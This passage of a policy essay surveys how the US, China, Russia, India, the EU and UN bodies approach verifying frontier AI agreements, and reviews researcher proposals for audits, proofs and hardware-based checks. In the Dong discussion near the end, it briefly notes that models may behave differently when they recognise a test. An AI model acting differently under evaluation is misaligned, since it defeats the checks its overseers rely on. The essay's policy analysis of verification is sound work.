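Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said a country has sovereignty when it owns and uses the best available technology for its own people, which in practice would often mean buying American. "They build it; it's yours," he told delegates about American data centres. That promise is in tension with American plans to have exported chips report their location.

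The policy leaves more room for verification than its tone suggests. Kratsios objects to bureaucracies and centralised control, but an arrangement between two governments need not involve either. The administration has since agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the channel while it was still a proposal. The October statement predicts that AI will "increase confidence in arms control agreements" and urges states to hold treaty violators accountable. But no American official seems to have said publicly that foreigners could check an American data centre.

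President Trump came closest to endorsing international verification when he spoke about bioweapons. On 23 September 2025 he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the bioweapons ban by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. This was a surprise, since the United States had rejected the ban's verification protocol in 2001 and had shown little interest in the subject since.

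The administration published no plan afterwards. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. In December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not describe a system.

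Carnegie's Fluegel (2025) argues in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that other governments should worry less about the details missing from the speech and use the political opening. This is reasonable advice for anyone who wants a bioweapons inspectorate. The speech is weaker evidence about AI agreements, because Trump proposed using AI to check laboratories and did not propose that anyone check American AI.

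### What has China said?

China's official texts favour international institutions for AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports UN discussions on an AI governance body and calls for risk-based testing of AI systems. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises cooperation, shared rules and help for developing countries, which suits China's argument that a few states should not control the technology.

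Safety has become more prominent in these statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements, includes a call for stronger "detection and evaluation" over the entire life of AI systems. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China also asks states to keep weapon systems under human control and describes combining AI with dual-use chemicals as a growing risk, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

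None of these texts seems to commit China to letting foreigners check its developers. Evaluation could mean testing by Chinese agencies alone, and an organisation for cooperation need not have inspectors. China has not ruled out inspections either. It has long supported a binding protocol to verify the bioweapons ban, but its joint draft with Russia for a treaty against weapons in space left verification to a possible later protocol. An AI proposal modelled on the space draft would give other states a promise without an agreed way to check it, which might come later or not at all.

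### Russia, India and the European Union

Russia wants the UN to lead on AI and opposes rules written by a few Western governments or companies. Its diplomats made this argument for the AI resolution that a General Assembly committee adopted in November 2026. Russia is less supportive when other states choose the subject. In 2024, it and North Korea were the only states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Russia does not seem to have published a proposal for verifying limits on frontier AI. Its draft cyber treaty, which includes permanent bodies but no inspectors, is probably the best available guide to what it would propose.

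India has focused on access to AI and its use in development. Its national guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and give technical work to an AI safety institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for countries to work together on governance and standards. India has also joined Russia, China and the other BRICS members in a statement that puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and stresses national sovereignty. It has said little or nothing about inspections of AI. It has accepted IAEA inspectors at its civilian nuclear plants but kept them out of its military ones, so it might prefer a similar division for data centres.

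The EU has the most detailed powers over frontier developers, although it uses them as a market regulator. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about such a model, evaluate it and fine the developer. An American company that wants to sell such a model in Europe must therefore already accept scrutiny by a foreign public authority. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and these uses would be the hardest for a US–China agreement to cover.

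The EU and the United States have both signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Its parties report to a joint conference on what they have done to implement it, but the convention provides for no inspectors, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The EU does not appear to have proposed how rival governments should check each other's AI development.

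### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that created two AI bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They produce an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution requires the report to be relevant to policy but not to prescribe any.

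The panel could explain how reliably power meters reveal a training run, but it has no mandate to investigate a particular data centre or demand its records. Its work is also limited to non-military uses, so it is much weaker than a technical panel for an AI agreement would have to be. Even so, the United States objected to the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

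The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. UN officials launched it in New York in September 2025. The resolution scheduled the first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. Unlike in the cyber talks, no government can veto the text, but it isn't binding. Kratsios complained in New Delhi that the Dialogue and similar forums maintain "a general atmosphere of fear".

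Egriselda López chairs the Global Mechanism on cyber security and co-chairs the Dialogue. She has already dealt with disputes over who may appoint facilitators and admit experts, so she could warn AI negotiators about them early. Her two roles don't connect the forums legally, and neither forum can order a state to provide evidence. A government that distrusts her handling of one may also distrust her handling of the other.

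### What do Chinese and Western researchers propose?

Researchers have discussed verification much more openly than their governments have. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 12 authors from China and Western countries, including Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. The Safe AI Forum, which supports meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published it on 24 November. The paper represents neither government's policy.

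After reviewing earlier US–China cooperation, the paper examines how to turn a goal of AI governance into claims that someone can check. One such claim could be that every model served from a named data centre has passed an agreed test. The paper then discusses three approaches, which it treats as complementary:

- oversight-based verification, which in the disputed data centre could mean auditors who examine the storage system and interview its engineers;
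- proof-based verification, which could mean a mathematical proof that certain answers came from the declared model;
- infrastructure-based verification, which could mean evidence from chips, power meters or network taps.

Auditors need access and can be deceived, proofs are still too slow for the largest models, and measuring equipment needs protection from the host. In the example, the meter readings raised the suspicion but could not show why records were missing. Engineers might be able to explain why, and a proof might confirm part of their account if the model and some of the data survived.

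Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. They describe some mechanisms as more mature than others and conclude that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. An earlier paper with some of the same authors, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), compared areas of safety research by the risks that cooperation would create and found verification mechanisms and shared protocols particularly suitable for joint work. One advantage is that both sides need to understand a verification device anyway before they can trust it.

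Other proposals depend on a much larger political change. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both large training runs and dangerous research. They make verification central because they assume the parties will not trust each other. Shih and colleagues, by contrast, suggest research that governments could begin without first agreeing to limit anything.

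In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at China's Tsinghua University, argues that countries should start cooperating before relations improve rather than wait to rebuild trust. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites, seismographs and inspections because they distrusted each other. AI developers could similarly have independent testers examine a model before release, then keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

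Much of the article criticizes American practice. Dong argues that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for protecting companies and justifying export controls. From Beijing, such evaluations look inseparable from the companies' interests. Dong also accepts the American complaint that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification offers little reassurance. That is a more useful starting point than the official positions, since ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country regards the other as the problem.

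Dong is too optimistic about the technology in places, since cryptographic proofs do not yet work for a full frontier training run. The arms control comparison also needs qualifying, because Argentina and Brazil did build some trust before they began inspections. Dong acknowledges that checks would have to be continuous, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong also acknowledges that governments would still argue about who sets the red lines and who supplies the test data.

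Dong wants the checks to be independent and jointly designed, but does not say who should rule on a disputed result. Xiao, Dong's colleague at Tsinghua, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Chinese scholars at institutes like theirs sometimes test ideas that officials are not ready to endorse. There is no public sign that the Chinese government has adopted Dong's proposal.
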